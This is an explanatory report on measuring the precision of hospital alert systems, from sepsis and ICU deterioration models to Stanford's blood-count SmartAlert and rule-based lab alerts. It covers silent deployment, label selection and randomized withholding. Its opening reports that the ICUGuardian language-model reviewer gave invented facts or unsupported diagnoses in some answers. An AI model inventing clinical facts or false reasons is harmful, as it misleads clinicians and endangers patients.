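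A reviewer that explains its decisions can give false reasons. When Yang and colleagues asked ICUGuardian about its patients, 5.7 percent of its answers contained invented facts or unsupported diagnoses. The rate was 11.9 percent for the language model alone, which was tested on a separate set of questions.

The measured precision of such a system also depends on which alerts count as correct. Of ICUGuardian's 271 alerts about possible treatments, 195 had no matching treatment start in the test's time window. For 128 of those 195, doctors never started the treatment during the stay. However, the patient had a relevant abnormality at the time of 83 of these 128 alerts. Three intensive-care physicians reviewed 46 alerts, nearly all of which had come before a treatment, and judged the timing appropriate in 83 percent of their ratings. A doctor might find an alert about a real abnormality useful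 even if no treatment followed, but it is wrong under a strict count.

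## Measuring PPV before and after an alert goes live

How evaluators count alerts can change a system's PPV several-fold. PPV is harder to measure after launch, because clinicians who act on alerts change which outcomes can be observed.

### One system, several PPVs

From January to April 2026, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran a model called P-WIN in its pediatric intensive-care unit without showing the alerts to staff (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026, *P-WIN deployment*). Every 30 minutes, the model scored each patient's risk of a critical event, defined as cardiac arrest with resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of dilute epinephrine or unplanned intubation. An alert counted as correct if one of these events followed 1 to 24 hours later. After each alert, the software stayed silent about that patient for 12 hours.

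The researchers compared P-WIN with an existing rule-based warning tool and with the list of high-risk patients that staff drew up at a meeting (a huddle) every 12 hours.

| | P-WIN | Warning tool | Staff huddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| PPV per admission | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| PPV per alert | 4% | 3% | 10% |

PPV per admission is the number of admissions in which a correct alert preceded the first event, divided by the number of admissions with any alert. By that measure, the three methods were equally precise. PPV per alert is the share of individual alerts that were correct. By that measure, the staff were more than twice as precise as P-WIN, though they found far fewer events.

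Repeated alerts explain much of the gap between P-WIN's two figures. For some patients, it fired about every 12 hours, as often as the pause allowed, throughout the three days before the first event. Only the last two of those six alerts fall within the 24-hour window. Such a patient counts as one success when PPV is calculated by admission, but as two correct alerts and four false ones when it is calculated by alert. A patient who stays for weeks without an event can add many more false alerts but still counts as only one admission.

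An interrupted clinician experiences the PPV per alert. With about 96 patients in the unit and 0.21 alerts per patient-day, staff would receive roughly 20 alerts a day, and fewer than one would precede an event within 24 hours. Tweedy and colleagues doubt that a PPV of 4 percent suits a fully interruptive alert. They suggest passive displays for most scores and active notifications for only the highest-risk patients. They also argue that alert burden should guide the decision more than PPV.

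The length of the window matters just as much. Wong and colleagues, who tested Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems, also counted every score above the threshold, and the model produced a new score every 15 minutes. With the model and threshold at each site unchanged, PPV was 2 to 4 percent if sepsis had to follow within 4 hours, 3 to 5 percent within 12 hours, and 13 to 26 percent at any time in the stay.

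A long window makes an alert look more precise, but the extra alarms it counts as correct may be of little use. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* notes that an alarm more than half a day before sepsis may not prompt any specific treatment. The study used windows of up to 100 hours as a check, because a model that still performs well that far ahead is probably detecting general illness instead of approaching sepsis. Performance fell toward chance in data from Berlin but stayed high in a widely used American dataset.

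Rules about repeats and exclusions also change the count. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, P-WIN's earlier test on past records, compared pauses of 0, 12 and 24 hours after each alert, and scores computed every 1, 2 or 12 hours. In the 2026 run, the researchers counted 99 of the unit's 363 recorded critical events. They excluded events in the first hour of an admission, which no alert could have predicted an hour ahead, and any that followed another within 24 hours.

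Grouping alerts into episodes can greatly reduce alert volume. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, which scores cardiac intensive-care patients every five minutes. At a threshold that catches 90 percent of positive five-minute windows, it would produce 21.2 alerts per patient-day if every window counted separately, and 2.1 if the software grouped them into episodes. Reporting the sensitivity of one version with the alert volume of the other would misrepresent the system's performance.

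Counting is simpler for a stability alert, because each order has one result, which is either stable or not. A hospital still has to decide how to count alerts when a doctor dismisses the pop-up, edits the order and signs it again. If the alert fires twice and both count, orders that doctors edit often will have more weight in the PPV. Counting one alert per order, judged on the whole panel, comes closest to the doctor's actual decision.

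### Running the model silently

A team can measure PPV before launch by running the model on live patients and storing its output where no clinician sees it, which is called silent deployment. Nobody acts on the predictions, so nearly every test goes ahead and the team can check the predictions against the test results.

Corbin and colleagues at Stanford trained twelve models on test orders from 2015 to 2021 to predict whether a component of a blood count, a component of a metabolic panel, or a magnesium test would be abnormal. From January 11 to February 15, 2023, their DEPLOYR software ran the models in the live medical record whenever a doctor signed such an order. Another program later fetched the results and matched them to the predictions.

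All twelve models had a lower AUROC in the live record than on past data. The drop ranged from 1 to 8 points and averaged about 5. The table shows six of the models, with the share of normal results as the base rate.

| Test | AUROC, past data | AUROC, silent run | Normal results, past data | Normal results, silent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | 50% | 53% |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | 71% | 73% |
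| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | 74% | 79% |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | 88% | 83% |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | 94% | 92% |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | 85% | 86% |

The shifts in base rate alone would change PPV. Suppose a threshold for sodium had given a PPV of 90 percent on the past data. With 83 percent of results normal instead of 88, and the same likelihood ratio, PPV would fall to 86 percent by the odds formula. The lower AUROC would probably reduce it further. For platelets, the shift in base rate would raise a PPV of 90 percent to 92.

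Corbin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop in AUROC. Patients and practice may have changed since 2021. For magnesium, the average patient age was 62 in the silent run and 53 in the past data. Some data timestamped before the order in the research database may not have reached the live record by then. The team also had to translate each item in the live record into the form the models had learned from, and some translations were imperfect.

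A silent run can also expose a mistake in how researchers chose their past cases. If they excluded patients based on something nobody could know when the order was placed, such as the eventual length of stay, the live model will score patients it was never tested on.

MedROAD shows another mismatch that a test on past data cannot reveal. Two of its inputs describe the patient's medications. The research extract contained no prescriptions, so both inputs were zero in all 1.75 million training windows. A live feed would supply real values, which the system's neural networks had not been trained on. Boulanger's software now holds both inputs at zero until someone retrains the model on real medication data.

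P-WIN held up better. Its designers had chosen a threshold that caught 80 percent of events in 2021 and 2022. In the silent run, the same threshold caught 73 percent, with a confidence interval of 64 to 81 percent. PPV per admission was 12 percent, compared with 11 percent in the earlier data, and the number of alerts barely changed. The run also revealed intermittent failures in the data feed, which the hospital would have to fix before staff could rely on the alerts.

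At the earlier example's rate of 1,100 stability alerts a month, a silent run would have to last just over three months to measure a PPV near 90 percent to within one point.

Silent deployment cannot show how clinicians will respond. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, conclude that it can establish a model's local accuracy and expected alert volume, but that showing a benefit to patients requires comparing care with and without the alerts. Silent deployment can also be impractical. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied already depended on sepsis alerts, so they could not run both versions of the model silently. They switched the alerts to the new version and ran the old one in the background.

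### Label selection after launch

Once a stability alert goes live, doctors cancel some of the flagged tests, so the hospital can check the alert only against the results of the remaining tests.

Suppose the alert flags 100 orders, and 90 of them would return stable results. Doctors cancel 60 of the 100. They know things about their patients that the model does not, so only 2 of the 60 cancelled tests would have shown a change.

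| | Would be stable | Would have changed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cancelled tests | 58 | 2 | 97%, but nobody sees it |
| 40 tests still run | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| All 100 flagged orders | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The laboratory's records show a PPV of 80 percent, but the true PPV is 90 percent. A team that trusted the records might tighten the threshold of an alert that already meets its target, or switch the alert off. The alert also does less harm than its true PPV suggests, because the doctors kept most of the tests that mattered.

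The gap in PPV arises because the doctors chose well which tests to cancel. If they had cancelled 60 of the 100 at random, about 6 of the cancelled tests would have shown a change, and the remaining 40 would still have a PPV of 90 percent. Random cancellation would still distort recall and specificity. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, the alert fired on 560 stable results and 40 changed ones, and stayed silent on 240 stable and 160 changed. If doctors cancelled 60 percent of the flagged tests at random, 224 stable and 16 changed results would remain in the flagged group. Measured PPV would still be 93 percent, but recall would appear to be 48 percent instead of 70, and specificity 91 percent instead of 80.

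Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, use the term label selection when the label (the true outcome) is available for only a selected part of the cases. They simulated 10,000 cases with a perfectly calibrated model whose true PPV was 75 percent and true AUROC 0.84, then hid some of the outcomes in five ways.

| Outcomes missing | Measured PPV | Measured AUROC |
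|---|---|---|
| Half, at random | 75% | 0.84 |
| Mostly cases the model finds easy | 63% | 0.68 |
| Mostly cases the model finds hard | 85% | 0.91 |
| Half of the positive cases | 61% | 0.84 |
| Half of the negative cases | 86% | 0.84 |

When doctors follow a stability alert, the easy cases are removed, as in the second row. When doctors also judge well which alerts to accept, positive cases in particular are removed, as in the fourth row. In the fourth and fifth rows, AUROC is correct but PPV is off by more than ten points, so a steady AUROC after launch does not show that the measured PPV is accurate.

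Missing easy cases do not affect calibration, because the remaining cases at each score still have the right mix of outcomes. When positive cases are missing, a calibrated model appears to predict too many positives. A calibration plot can therefore help a team tell which kind of case is missing, although real drift can distort the plot in the same way.

Corbin and colleagues simulated the launch of real laboratory models for hematocrit, troponin I and sodium, each tested on 10,000 orders from 2020. An alert fired when the model was confident that a result would be normal or abnormal, and the simulation deleted the result of every order with an alert. Measured AUROC was up to 20 percent below the true value. Doctors ignore many alerts and order the test anyway, so a hospital that included those results would probably see a smaller gap. But even a much smaller drop could lead a hospital to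 conclude that a working model had failed.

### Withholding a random share of alerts

Weighting the tests that still ran by how often doctors cancel does not correct the PPV estimate. Doctors cancel for reasons that are not in the record, so the tests that ran do not represent the cancelled ones. In the example of 100 orders, 40 tests ran, so each would count 2.5 times. That turns 32 right and 8 wrong into 80 right and 20 wrong, and PPV is still 80 percent.

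As a remedy, Corbin and colleagues propose randomly withholding a fixed share of alerts. When an order qualifies for an alert, the software draws a random number to decide whether to show it. If the alert is withheld, the doctor proceeds as usual and the test runs. The withheld cases are a random sample of all the orders the model would have flagged, so their results can be used to estimate the alert's true PPV.

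To estimate recall, specificity or AUROC, the team has to combine the withheld cases, each weighted by the inverse of the withheld share, with the orders that never qualified for an alert. In the example of 1,000 orders, withholding 10 percent of the 600 alerts gives 60 cases, of which about 56 are stable and 4 changed. Weighted by ten, they represent 560 stable and 40 changed results. Adding the 240 stable and 160 changed results from orders that never qualified for an alert again gives a recall of 70 percent and a specificity of 80 percent.

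The team leaves out the results of alerts that doctors saw and overrode, because doctors chose which alerts to override. In the simulations, this method recovered the true AUROC at every threshold and every withheld share. The estimates became noisier as the share shrank, because each withheld case counts for more (100 times at a 1 percent share).

The drawback is losing the benefit that the unseen alerts would have had. In the table, we assume that there are 1,100 qualifying orders a month and that doctors would cancel half of them.

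| Share withheld | Alerts withheld per month | Extra tests per month | Months to measure a 90% PPV within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 | 28 | 7 |
| 10% | 110 | 55 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 220 | 110 | 1.7 |

All three rows require about 190 extra tests by the time the estimate is ready, because its precision depends on the number of withheld alerts. Withholding a larger share produces the estimate sooner with the same number of extra tests. A hospital could therefore withhold a fifth of its alerts in the first two months, when it knows least about the alert, and a twentieth afterwards.

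Withholding a stability alert is easy to justify, since the patient only gets a blood draw the doctor had already ordered. Withholding a deterioration alert means the software detects a danger and tells no one. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) treats the size of the unalerted group as a trade-off. A larger group makes the updated model more accurate for everyone else, but more patients go without a score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that such groups are generally necessary for monitoring and updating these models. Patients in them can still receive every treatment, and their doctors lack only the score.

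The random draw that decides whether to withhold an alert also has to account for how the alert repeats. If a model scores patients every 15 minutes and the software withholds one alert at a time, the model would fire again at the next score. The software would have to withhold all alerts about a patient for the whole episode, which is riskier for the patient. With a stability alert, one draw per order is enough to measure PPV.

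Withheld alerts can also serve as the control group in a randomized trial, as they do in the silent arm of the trial of the Stanford blood-count alert.

### Prevented events that count as false alerts

With a deterioration alert, the outcome is visible, but the alert may have changed it. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert and the patient gets antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop septic shock, and the alert will then look false in the records.

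*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates the chance of septic shock if the patient receives only standard care. Once clinicians give additional treatment because of the alert, the outcome no longer tests that prediction. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatment a confounding medical intervention.

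The lenient deterioration alert from the earlier table fired 150 times and caught 30 of 40 cases, for a PPV of 20 percent and recall of 75 percent. If staff respond and prevent 10 of the 30 events it caught, the records show 20 correct alerts out of 150 and 30 events in total, so PPV appears to be 13 percent and recall 67 percent. If staff prevented all 30, both would appear to be zero. Measured PPV and recall fall as the alert helps staff prevent more events, and a team that raised the threshold to restore the PPV would lose some of the warnings that had worked.

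An alert can also bias its measured PPV upward when a clinician's action defines the event. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the usual definition requires, and a patient who would otherwise have had neither can then count as a true positive. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that the rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its historical level after the new model went live, which makes a large effect unlikely.

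Comparing event rates in this way is also a useful first check for prevention. If PPV and the overall event rate both fall, prevention is a plausible explanation, but if PPV falls and the event rate does not, a change in the model or its data is more likely. Neither pattern is proof, because the mix of patients can also change.

Researchers can also estimate what would have happened without the extra treatment by keeping only patients who received standard care and giving more weight to those who resemble the treated ones. This method has the same weakness as weighting by how often doctors cancel, since doctors treat patients partly for reasons that the record does not contain. Randomly withholding alerts avoids that weakness. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction in outcomes from using the model* (2020) argues more broadly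 that accuracy on past records does not measure how many bad outcomes the alerts will prevent. Ideally, a randomized trial would measure that directly.

### Moving a threshold to another hospital or year

MedROAD's configuration file set the alert threshold at 0.72. When Boulanger applied that threshold to 5,049 held-out patients from a Boston hospital's cardiac units, the F1 score was 0.078. The model was sound, with an AUROC of 0.816 and probabilities that closely matched observed rates. But only 4.4 percent of the five-minute windows came before an event, so a calibrated model would rarely give a window a 72 percent chance. A threshold of 0.153 gave the highest F1 in this cohort, about 0.31, with a PPV of 27.9 percent and a recall of 35.2 percent.

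This is weaker evidence about transfer than it appears, because nobody had fitted the 0.72 threshold to any group of patients. But it shows what happens when a hospital inherits a threshold without checking it. Boulanger points out that staff are unlikely to notice the failure, because the only sign is that the alert rarely fires.

The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues provide better evidence. Each had tuned Epic's sepsis model to its own patients, and each needed a different alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases: 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's.

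Time can have a similar effect within one hospital. Boulanger trained the MedROAD models on earlier admissions and tested them on the most recent three-year band, in which the share of positive windows had risen from 4.4 to 6.0 percent. The combined model ranked patients as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.817. But the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 1.9 percentage points, which is large when the average risk is 6 percent. Refitting the probabilities to the newer data reduced the gap to almost zero.

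A team that sets its alert threshold from a PPV target or F1 has to find the threshold again at each hospital, as the albumin example showed. A threshold based on the relative harm of missed events and false alerts is easier to reuse. If a missed event does five times as much harm as a false alert, Boulanger's formula gives a threshold of about 0.17 whatever the event rate, although each hospital still has to recalibrate the model first.

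### What to recheck when the base rate moves

The odds formula predicts how PPV should change with the base rate if nothing else changes. Suppose a stability alert has a PPV of 90 percent when 80 percent of results are stable. PPV should fall to 84 percent if the share of stable results falls to 70 percent, and to 77 percent if the share falls to 60 percent. If the share rises to 90 percent, PPV should rise to 95 percent. A team can compare this prediction with the PPV measured among withheld alerts. If the two agree, the change in base rate explains the change in PPV. If the measured PPV is much lower, the model or its data probably have a problem too.

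Often the likelihood ratio changes along with the base rate. Tuttle and colleagues reported the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model by age, using the same threshold for everyone:

| Age | Share with sepsis | Recall | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99.2% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91.1% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 67.8% | 14% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but PPV was lower, at 14 percent compared with 23 percent. By the odds formula, the difference in prevalence alone should have raised PPV to about 76 percent. PPV fell because the alert fired on 32 percent of older patients without sepsis and on less than 1 percent of younger ones. A hospital whose patient population ages could therefore see more sepsis and a lower PPV.

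When the base rate moves, a team should recheck the following, using withheld alerts and orders without an alert so that label selection does not distort the figures:

1. The base rate itself, separately for each unit and major patient group.
2. The false-positive rate and recall at the current threshold, since PPV can fall through either.
3. Calibration near the threshold, especially if the threshold is a probability.
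4. The number of alerts per day, which may exceed the alert budget even if PPV improves.
5. The inputs, including missing data, new test codes and any change in the laboratory's equipment or reference ranges.

If the likelihood ratio has held steady, the team can usually keep the model and choose a new threshold on recent data. If it has fallen, a stricter threshold may restore PPV only by greatly reducing recall, so retraining is better. The team should retrain on withheld and unflagged cases, weighted as before, because the tests that doctors still ran after seeing an alert are a biased sample.

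A successful stability alert can lower the base rate. If doctors learn from it which tests are pointless and stop ordering them, a smaller share of the remaining orders will have stable results. The model will also have fewer recent results on which to base its predictions. The resulting decline in PPV is real and will also appear among withheld alerts. By then, doctors may no longer need the alert. The hospital can test this by withholding a larger share of alerts and watching whether doctors go back to ordering the tests every morning.

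## The Stanford blood-count alert: a randomized test

Stanford tested its blood-count alert, SmartAlert, by showing it to the doctors of some patients and logging it silently for the others. The silent group shows how many tests doctors would have run without the alert, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### What doctors asked for

Rabbani, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Targeting Repetitive Laboratory Testing with Electronic Health Records-Embedded Predictive Decision Support*, describe an earlier Stanford tool, built into the health record, that predicted the results of repeat tests from a patient's previous results. They interviewed physicians, tested the tool's usability and ran it on past laboratory data. Physicians blamed the overuse of blood tests on culture and on not realizing that an order was a repeat. Thirteen of 15 expected the tool to change what they ordered.

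On average, the physicians wanted the prediction to be 85 percent certain before they would stop a routine recurring order, and 90 percent certain before an alert interrupted them. Under the cost rule, the first figure implies that wrongly cancelling a useful test does about 5.7 times as much harm as avoiding a needless one does good. The extra five points imply that an interruption does harm equal to about a third of the benefit of avoiding one needless test. Doctors don't think in such units, and a five-point gap between two averages from a small group could be noise. Still, a higher threshold for alerts makes sense, because the expected benefit must also outweigh the interruption.

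Both figures describe the certainty of a single prediction, so they correspond to a minimum probability for each alert. An alert with an average PPV of 90 percent would include some predictions that these physicians did not want to see. Rabbani and colleagues applied the accepted thresholds to past data and estimated that filtering could have removed 22 percent of repeat chemistry panels if doctors had always followed the advice. The physicians gave their preferences about a prototype, and SmartAlert later used a different model.

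### How SmartAlert works

The Stanford team trained SmartAlert's model on seven years of the hospital's inpatient records. Like the stability models described earlier, the model predicts a range of values for each component of the blood count but does not set the limits for "stable". The team then interviewed 20 clinicians from several inpatient specialties to design the pop-up and to agree on how far each component could move and still count as stable.

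Every six hours, the software sends current data from the health record to the model and stores the prediction in the record. When a clinician orders blood counts to run daily or more often, the record system uses the stored prediction to determine whether to open the pop-up. An order for a single blood count does not trigger it.

Storing the prediction lets the pop-up open without waiting for the model, but the prediction can be up to six hours old. A patient who started bleeding three hours ago may still have a "stable" prediction from before the bleed. The clinician will usually know about the bleeding, though, and can dismiss the alert.

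The display rule creates a less obvious mismatch, because the model predicts the next result but a daily order covers every morning until someone stops it. If each day's count has a 13 percent chance of showing a change, and the days are independent, the chance of three stable counts in a row is 66 percent. Dropping a standing order is therefore a bigger decision than skipping one test, unless the doctor reconsiders the next day.

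On July 25, 2024, Stanford turned SmartAlert on for all inpatients except those in intensive care or on the bone marrow transplant service. The software assigned each patient at random to a displayed alert or a silent one. Because it randomized patients rather than doctors, a doctor could see the alert for one patient and then order fewer blood counts for another in the silent group. That would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

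### The accuracy of the predictions

By November 5, 2024, the model had made 311,012 predictions for 9,537 patients, 74 percent of them "stable". The team compared each prediction with the patient's next blood count if it came within 28 hours. PPV was 87 percent, sensitivity 77 percent, specificity 44 percent and NPV 28 percent. The developers considered a high PPV particularly important because missing an unstable result does the patient the most harm.

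These four percentages are enough to reconstruct the full table. The counts below are calculated from the rounded percentages and scaled to 1,000 predictions. They cover only patients whose doctors ordered another blood count.

| | Next count stable | Next count changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stable | 639 | 95 | 734 |
| Predicted unstable | 191 | 75 | 266 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

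About 83 percent of all repeat counts were stable. The odds formula gives that figure from the PPV, sensitivity and specificity, and the published NPV is consistent with it. Among the counts the model predicted would be stable, 87 percent were, about 4 points more. The model also predicted "stable" for 95 of the 170 counts that changed, or 56 percent.

The second number is more relevant to the developers' worry about missed changes. More than half of the changes occurred in cases where the software would advise against the test. The PPV of 87 percent is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of it comes from the base rate. How much the missed changes matter depends on their size, since a hemoglobin that moves just beyond the agreed limit counts as a change, and so does one that drops by three grams.

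Whether the model improves on a simple policy depends on the ratio of the harm of a hidden change to the benefit of avoiding a needless test. If doctors followed every alert, the model would be the best choice only when that ratio was between about 2.5 and 6.7. Below that range, the hospital would do better to advise against every repeat count, and above it, to have no alert at all. The physicians' 85 percent implies a ratio of 5.7, which is inside the range, though not by much. Adding the burden they seemed to attach to an interruption would push the model's net benefit below zero, but one accepted alert can cancel several mornings of tests, which spreads that burden over more than one test.

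The interim accuracy figures describe predictions, but only 1,211 of about 230,000 "stable" predictions led to an alert, displayed or silent. Patients tested once a day contribute up to four predictions for each result, so the 311,012 predictions represent far fewer blood counts. PPV among the orders that triggered an alert could be higher or lower than 87 percent. It would probably be higher if patients on daily orders are steadier than those tested several times a day.

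Label selection can't have affected these numbers much, because only 146 patients had a displayed alert in this period. Doctors' ordinary choices matter more, because doctors are more likely to repeat a count when they are worried. The patients in the table were therefore probably less stable than those whose counts were not repeated. They are the right group for judging an alert about ordered tests, but the figures do not describe inpatients in general.

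The recall of 77 percent is much higher than the ceiling of about 29 percent that the models in *Probabilistic Prediction of Laboratory Test Information Yield* implied for a blood-count alert at 90 percent precision. The lower PPV explains part of the difference, and the clinicians' limits probably explain much of the rest. If the three components changed independently, each would have to be stable about 94 percent of the time for 83 percent of whole panels to be stable, which suggests fairly wide limits. Jiang and colleagues, from the same Stanford team, reported at an earlier conference that the live system reached "desired precision at good recall", which fits a design that puts precision first.

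### What doctors did when they saw it

In the interim data, 66 percent of the 489 patients with a silent alert had another blood count within 28 hours, compared with 47 percent of the 146 patients with a displayed alert. The difference was 19 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 10 to 28), a relative reduction of 29 percent.

The silent-alert group had 489 patients and the displayed-alert group had 146, a difference that an even random split would almost never produce. The software may have assigned fewer patients to the displayed alert on purpose, which would not bias the comparison. If instead something after randomization kept alerts from appearing, the groups could differ in other ways too. Silent alerts fired about twice per patient and displayed ones about one and a half times, as one would expect if some doctors who saw the alert did not place the order again.

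Liang and colleagues later reported on a longer pilot of 9,270 admissions in eight acute care units at two hospitals between August 15, 2024, and March 15, 2025. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after a displayed alert, compared with 1.82 in the control group, a statistically significant reduction of 15 percent (p < 0.01). The two study periods overlap by almost three months, so their results are not independent.

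The interim reduction of 29 percent and the pilot's 15 percent measure different outcomes, so the drop does not show that the effect faded. The interim outcome was whether a patient had any blood count within 28 hours, and the pilot's was the number of counts within 52 hours. In absolute terms, the alert spared 19 tests per 100 patients in the interim analysis, if each patient who avoided testing avoided only one test, and 28 tests per 100 alerts in the pilot. The relative reduction is smaller in the pilot mainly because the longer window contains more tests, including those that doctors reordered the next day. The 15 percent is the better guide to how much blood the alert saves.

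Both figures apply only to patients whose orders triggered an alert. In the first 103 days, SmartAlert triggered about 12 times a day, including silent alerts. If a hospital displayed all of them and each avoided 0.28 counts, it would run about 1,200 fewer blood counts a year. Stanford performs about 500,000 repetitive blood counts, metabolic panels, magnesium tests and phosphorus tests a year. The alert reaches few of these tests mostly because it fires only when a doctor signs an order. A doctor may sign a daily order once, early in the stay, and the order then generates a test each morning. If the patient becomes stable on the fourth day, no alert would fire until someone renewed the order. An alert that also reviewed existing orders would reach more of this testing, but it would interrupt doctors when they are not ordering anything.

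### The safety result

The pilot found no adverse effect on its secondary safety outcomes, which is reassuring about large harms, but the trial was too small to detect small ones. If alerts fired in the same share of admissions as in the interim data (7 percent), about 620 of the 9,270 admissions had one, or 310 patients per group if split evenly. If 5 percent of the silent group needed a transfer to intensive care, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the rate in the displayed group reached about 11 percent.

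Few patients were at risk of harm. With 0.28 fewer blood counts per alert, 310 patients would miss about 87 counts. At a PPV of 87 percent, about 11 of those would have shown a change, or fewer if doctors still ordered the counts that mattered. If one in 20 of these missed changes delayed treatment, the expected number of delays would be about 0.5. A trial could therefore easily find no harm even if the alert causes some, though by the same arithmetic such harm would probably be rare.

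### Why doctors dismissed it

The most common reason doctors gave for dismissing the alert was medical necessity, which explains little about why the patient needed the test. In written comments, some doctors said the patient was about to have a procedure or had just had one, was taking drugs that affect blood counts, or had symptoms they were watching. Others disagreed that the results were stable.

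These reasons point to different problems. A doctor who thinks the results are unstable is disputing the prediction, and the next count will show whether it was right. A surgeon who wants a current hemoglobin before an operation may agree that it will be unchanged and need the test anyway. The alert then counts as correct, and a higher PPV would not make it more useful. Excluding patients with a scheduled procedure would help more than a stricter threshold. A drug that lowers blood counts is an intermediate case, because a model can account for the prescription if its inputs include it.

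Acharya and colleagues report that clinicians generally responded positively to the alert. The team plans to refine the interface and keep monitoring safety, accuracy and fairness.

### Alerts that use no model

Fixed rules can also discourage repeat tests, and several hospitals have built alerts that use them. SmartAlert's model raised PPV only a little above the base rate, so a good rule might do as much at a lower cost.

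The largest effect comes from a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) of an alert about repeat hemoglobin A1c tests, which measure average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Repeating the test within 30 days is rarely useful. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that randomized each patient when a clinician started to order a repeat within that period. For half of the patients, a pop-up showed the date and result of the last test and removed the new order by default. For the other half, no pop-up appeared.

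Over three months, clinicians signed 18 orders for the 172 patients in the alert group (10 percent) and 104 for the 161 patients in the control group (65 percent). Clinicians clicked "lab still needed" 34 times but never signed the order in 16 of those cases. One clinician wrote that the patient had received a pancreas transplant, which can change blood sugar enough to make the rule wrong. Twenty-five of the 249 clinicians had patients in both groups, which would tend to narrow the difference between the groups.

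The A1c alert had a far larger effect than Stanford's, and accuracy is only part of the reason. Many clinicians probably learned from the A1c alert that someone had already run the test, whereas the doctor who orders a daily blood count knows about yesterday's result and usually expects today's to be similar. Ordering an A1c is also a single decision, while the daily count is a habit that a whole team shares. Sarkisian and colleagues counted signed orders and Liang and colleagues counted completed tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

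An older trial by Bates and colleagues, which *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals* summarizes, covered more tests and more than 11,000 patients. In the intervention group, a reminder appeared when a doctor reordered a test within a set interval for that test. Doctors cancelled 69 percent of the orders that triggered a reminder. The hospital performed 27 percent of the redundant tests ordered in the intervention group, compared with 51 percent in the control group.

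In all three randomized trials, many of the flagged tests never happened even without an alert, because patients went home or doctors changed their minds. At Stanford, 34 percent of patients in the silent group had no blood count within 28 hours. At UCLA, clinicians in the control group did not sign about 35 percent of the orders they started, and in the trial by Bates and colleagues, 49 percent of the redundant tests in the control group did not take place. Acceptance rates include such tests, so they overstate how many tests an alert prevents. In the Bates trial, clinicians cancelled 69 percent of the flagged orders, but the share of tests performed was only 24 percentage points lower than in the control group.

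That makes New York University's blood-count alert hard to assess. Saxena, Yang and colleagues, in *A Campus-Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS*, describe a rule that fires when a patient has had two recent blood counts within 72 hours with normal white cells and platelets, and hemoglobin that is at least 8 g/dL and has changed by no more than 1 g/dL. Over two and a half years at four hospitals, the alert fired 193,000 times, and clinicians then chose not to order a count in nearly 37,000 cases.

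Saxena and colleagues describe this as a 20 percent reduction in blood-count orders. The 37,000 cases are 19 percent of the alerts, so the reduction probably refers to flagged orders rather than all blood counts. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the 37,000 orders clinicians would have dropped anyway. The estimated savings of $375,000 to $1.1 million, which assume a cost of roughly $10 to $30 per count, are uncertain for the same reason. The team has not yet assessed whether quality of care declined.

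The override reasons at NYU were also vaguer than those at Stanford, and the most common written ones included "trend", "Covid" and "monitor". A doctor who wants to follow a trend is not claiming that the next result will differ, so a more accurate prediction might not persuade that doctor either. The NYU alert also fired about 210 times a day, while Stanford's displayed alert appeared about twice a day. Alert fatigue is therefore a much more serious concern at NYU, although its alerts were spread over four hospitals.

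At Massachusetts General Hospital, the alert fires according to how often the doctor requests a blood count with a differential, which breaks the white cells down by type. It does not use the patient's results. When the analyzer cannot produce a differential, a technologist has to count cells under a microscope, and the hospital was short of technologists. Carpenter (2025) reports that a quarter of inpatient differentials needed a manual count, and complex ones could take more than 30 minutes. When the laboratory consulted clinicians in medicine and oncology, they agreed that daily differentials were unnecessary. The hospital still excluded cancer patients, active transplant patients and research participants from the alert.

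The pop-up offers ready-made alternatives, such as a daily count without the differential. After the hospital introduced it in July 2022, counts with differentials fell 32 percent and manual differentials 22 percent. Clinicians accepted 33 percent of the alerts for daily orders, 45 percent for as-needed orders and 55 percent for orders more than once a day. At the other hospitals in the system, counts with differentials fell 9 to 54 percent. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed.

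The alert mainly saved technologists' time. Counts without a differential rose as counts with one fell, so many patients still had the same blood draw. The hospital estimated that the alert freed about 2,700 hours of technologist time a year, while the direct saving was only 34 cents per avoided differential.

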